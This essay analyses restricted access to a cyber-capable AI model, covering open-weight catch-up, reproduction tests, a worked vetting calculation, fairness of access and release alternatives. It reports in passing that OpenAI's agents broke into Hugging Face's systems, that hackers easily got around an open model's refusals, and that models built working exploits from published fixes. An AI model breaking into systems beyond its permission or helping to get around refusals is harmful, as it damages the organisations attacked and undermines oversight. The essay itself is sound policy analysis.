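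Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes it as close to American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page ranked it as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. If Epoch AI counted back from GLM-5.3's release, those closed models date from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. So six months after Anthropic announced Glasswing, its partners apparently still had an ability that nobody could get from a downloadable model.

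The true gap could be wider than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from the outside companies that ran the open-weight models for the private tests, because a poor set-up can make a model look weaker.

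Attackers can also catch up without open-weight models. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that, according to most assessments, China either already has comparable models or will have them within slightly less than a year. The measurements above would not include a model that a state kept to itself.

The lag is long enough to be useful, but not all defenders have used it well. Seven months into Glasswing, maintainers of open-source software had marked as fixed only about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If an equally capable open-weight model had appeared then, its users could have looked for many of the same flaws in software that was still vulnerable. Large companies that fixed hundreds of flaws in the same period benefited much more from the delay.

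If the lag is fixed, each restriction should also have an end date. Once anyone can download a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, blocking that work on a hosted model hinders honest users and barely slows attackers. Restrictions still make sense for newer abilities that open-weight models lack.

### Weaker models found some of the same flaws

If already public models could do what Mythos Preview did, Glasswing gave its members no head start. Within days of the announcement, security companies tested such models on flaws that Anthropic had made public.

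Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports tests by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. AISLE gave eight small or inexpensive models just the relevant code and asked them to assess it. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it fully, another explained most of it, and one declared the code safe.

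AISLE had already done a large part of the work by choosing the code. Its question about the OpenBSD flaw also pointed the models towards the kind of mistake to look for, as a penetration tester notes in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review of the dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fort acknowledges the tests don't show that open models can find and exploit such flaws unaided, but he argues that a well-built system can narrow the search first and leave the model with an easier question.

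After a reader raised the problem of false alarms, AISLE gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. The models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Repaired code is a hard case because it looks much like the flawed version, so the error rate on ordinary code is probably lower. Still, reports from a tool like this would need a lot of checking before anyone sent them to volunteers.

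Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, reported a test closer to the original task in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five public models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find it. Each model had eight attempts at each of the two flaws. None of the 80 attempts fully identified either flaw. A model picked the right part of the file as its main finding and explained some of the problem in only three attempts.

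When Semgrep showed the models only the relevant function, the three leading ones recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time. Full explanations of the OpenBSD flaw were still rare, appearing in four of 40 attempts, and one of those four ended by calling the code safe. The forum review's claim that the models "still mostly failed" at this stage is fair for OpenBSD but too harsh for FreeBSD.

Vidoc Security, another company, reached a conclusion between the two. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the key building blocks, but that making them work reliably was still the hard part.

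All of these tests started from known flaws. A tester who knows where the answer is can narrow the task until a weak model succeeds, whereas a real search covers thousands of files, which may contain no serious flaws. The companies also had commercial interests. AISLE gains if customers think the surrounding system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells tools that narrow the search before a model analyzes the code, and in May OpenAI named it as a partner in its trusted-access work.

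Results from real software are mixed. Before Glasswing began, Anthropic reported that the publicly available Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Public models could therefore do valuable work of this kind, though Mythos later found far more flaws in the same browser. But in a scan of curl that its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described in the spring, Mythos found one low-severity flaw, whereas other AI tools had earlier found a dozen or more. Those tools may have already found the easy flaws, and curl is among the most heavily checked open-source programs.

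The gap is clearer for building exploits. On the same 41 Chrome flaws that the governments used, Mythos Preview took full control in 16 to 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two, according to the forum review. Anthropic also asked its models to work backwards from 18 recent Firefox security fixes to the flaws they repaired. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits. With their safeguards off, Anthropic's public models also built some, but fewer.

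The evidence therefore supports restricting help with exploits more than it supports restricting the search for flaws. Anthropic has made the same distinction in its public filters since Fable 5.1.

### Vetting can be deceived

No reviewer will catch every dishonest applicant. How much this matters depends on how many get through and what each can do. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 1% of them are malicious, and vetting rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the others.

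| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Admitted | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Rejected | 95 | 495 | 590 |

Only about one admitted user in 1,900 is malicious. The reviewers are right 95% of the time, but honest applicants are so much more common than malicious ones that 495 of the 590 people the developer turns away (84%) meant no harm.

If each malicious user causes $200,000 of damage before the developer cuts them off, the five who get in cause $1 million in total. Spread over 9,405 legitimate users, that is about $106 each, so the programme does more good than harm if the average legitimate user prevents more than $106 of damage. Most professional security teams would probably exceed that easily.

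On the same figures, vetting prevents $19 million of damage by keeping out 95 malicious users, but it also shuts out 495 legitimate ones. Admitting everyone would be better only if those 495 would have prevented an average of more than about $38,000 of damage each. Some might prevent that much, particularly if they protect a hospital.

The calculation changes if one user could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each malicious user who gains access has a 1% chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million people. With five such users, the chance of at least one epidemic is about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵). No plausible benefit to 9,405 legitimate users would outweigh that risk. To reduce the chance to one in 10,000, reviewers would have to reject 99.99% of malicious applicants, far more than anyone could expect from checks on documents and employment.

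The same quality of vetting may therefore be good enough for most cyber work but not for the most dangerous biology. The boundary is not exact, because a single flaw in widely used software can let an attacker into thousands of organisations, and an attack on a power grid can kill people. Anthropic's stricter conditions for teams that test critical systems fit this reasoning, as does its decision to keep the biology filters on for approved hackers.

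The real numbers could be much worse than in the example. Anthropic lets a refused organisation reapply after seven days. If each malicious applicant tried three times, with an independent 5% chance of approval each time, about 14 of the 100 would get in rather than five (1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%). Attackers can also steal an account. If they took over 0.1% of the 9,405 legitimate accounts, that would add about nine malicious users to the five approved in the example. The outsiders who reportedly reached Mythos Preview didn't need to apply or steal an account, because they had a contractor's login.

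Monitoring is the main reply to this objection. A developer that notices an attack within an hour limits what a dishonest user can do, so vetting doesn't have to be perfect. Monitoring works better against a long hacking operation, which requires many requests, than against the misuse of dangerous knowledge that a user could write down after one conversation.

AI companies could test their vetting by paying people to submit false applications, much as they pay people to attack their filters. Without such a test, a low number of known false applications is weak evidence that vetting works, because an applicant who fooled the reviewers looks like any other customer.

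### Who decides who may defend themselves

In a vetted programme, a few companies choose which defenders get the best tools. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Their choices also affect competition between security companies. A start-up without access may lose customers to an approved rival that finds flaws faster, even if the start-up's staff are better.

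Rules that keep attackers out tend to exclude small defenders too. Anthropic's conditions for Red Team Access shut out freelancers and many new firms. The 495 legitimate applicants rejected in the example would mostly be people who lack the right paperwork, including hobbyists who report flaws for free and researchers in countries whose certificates the reviewers don't recognise.

Many governments are concerned about unequal access between countries. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026), from the British foreign-policy think tank Chatham House, observed that Britain and the European Union had secured some access or offers of it, while most other countries had none. The American export controls later that month showed that even allies could lose their access. Ee and Kraprayoon note that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms, although the world's digital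 infrastructure depends on organisations in many countries.

Fort objects for a different reason. He worries that if people believe only a restricted model can do this work, organisations will delay adopting tools that already exist, and one company will control an important means of defence.

Developers can reasonably answer that somebody has to choose who gets the model unless everyone does, including attackers. They have also made the choice less arbitrary. Glasswing worked by invitation, but Anthropic now publishes the requirements for each tier, so applicants can see which ones they don't meet. OpenAI expects to widen access as its checks improve. Even with published requirements, the company still judges its own decisions. An independent appeal process and figures on approvals by country and size of organisation would show whether the rules treat small and foreign applicants fairly.

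Supporters of the theory think the companies can't fix the imbalance alone. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call the companies' programmes important but limited in scope and want the US government to lead a larger one. That programme would have more money and reach, but it would give more power to a government that has already cut off allied defenders.

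Who gets an unfiltered model is a secondary question for many of the organisations that most need help, because they couldn't do much with an approved account. A hospital or a water company often has few security staff and old equipment that it can't switch off to install a fix. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for both tools built for such organisations and the engineers to install them. They point to an American health research agency that is spending more than $40 million on systems to find and fix security flaws in hospitals.

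### False assurance and commercial motives

Restricting a model can also be good for business. Axios pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI sell their most powerful models while keeping them from criminals, at a time when both were considering going public. Calling a model too dangerous for general release also draws a lot of attention to it. After seeing the scan of curl, Stenberg called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, made a similar charge, citing AISLE's tests, though the forum review reports that he advises AISLE.

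Outsiders find it hard to check such claims when few people can use the model. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support restricted access, list this loss of transparency among its drawbacks. Government testers have partly made up for it. AISI described the improvement in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest it had seen, and the tests on Chrome flaws also show a real difference. The charge that Anthropic invented the danger is therefore weak. The company may still have exaggerated it, and the lower severity ratings that maintainers gave to its findings give some support to that view.

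A safeguard can be useful even if the company profits from it, as banks do from checking their customers' identities. But a commercial motive gives the company reasons to keep a restriction after open-weight models have caught up, or to approve a large customer that it ought to refuse.

Restricting access could give governments and companies false assurance, leading them to put off repairs. *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that finding and fixing flaws is a better strategy than restricting the leading tools. The two can work together, since the delay from restricting access is meant to allow time for repairs. Ee and Kraprayoon, on the other side of the debate, give the same warning, comparing restricted access without repairs to a lockdown during which nobody distributes a vaccine.

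Vetting Mythos customers does not prevent attacks that use models anyone can download. In October, Epoch AI researchers reported an experiment in which one such model, GLM-5.3, turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the repaired code but had not yet sent the update to users. Delivering updates faster helps prevent this kind of attack. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals.

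### Other ways to release a dangerous model

A developer could keep the model to itself. This prevents customers from misusing it and means the developer doesn't have to vet them, although someone could still steal the weights. Anthropic came close to this with Mythos Preview, but let selected defenders use the model. Withholding a model completely makes most sense when a single misuse could be catastrophic and defenders would gain little from access. It makes less sense for hacking, where other developers are a few months behind and defenders would lose the chance to prepare.

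At the other extreme, a developer can publish the weights. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replied that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

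Defenders whom vetting excludes can use open-weight models, and AISI adds that organisations can run them privately and cheaply. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Opus models and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. But attackers get the same savings, and the developer can't undo the release if it proves to be a mistake.

As a compromise, Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners for two weeks before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Two weeks is enough to find and fix some urgent flaws, but it is far shorter than the months that maintainers have needed to deal with Anthropic's reports. After the release, Z.ai could no longer restrict who used the model.

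Anthropic also offers products such as Claude Security, which return only findings and suggested patches, to people it hasn't individually vetted. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users direct the model themselves. OpenAI offers a comparable product, Codex Security, to selected open-source maintainers. Such products can reach small organisations that would never pass the vetting required of a red team, and they require less expertise. They can't replace direct access for penetration testers, who need to try out attacks, or for researchers with questions the designers didn't foresee.

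A protected product can still help an attacker. Anthropic says that Claude Security is for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program into their own account. Unless the product checks who maintains the code, it could give a stranger a list of unrepaired flaws. Returning only a patch is safer, but a patch still shows where the flaw is. In Epoch AI's experiment, a downloadable model worked from published fixes alone. To limit the risk, a developer could send findings about shared software to its maintainers first and give other customers the fix once an update is available.
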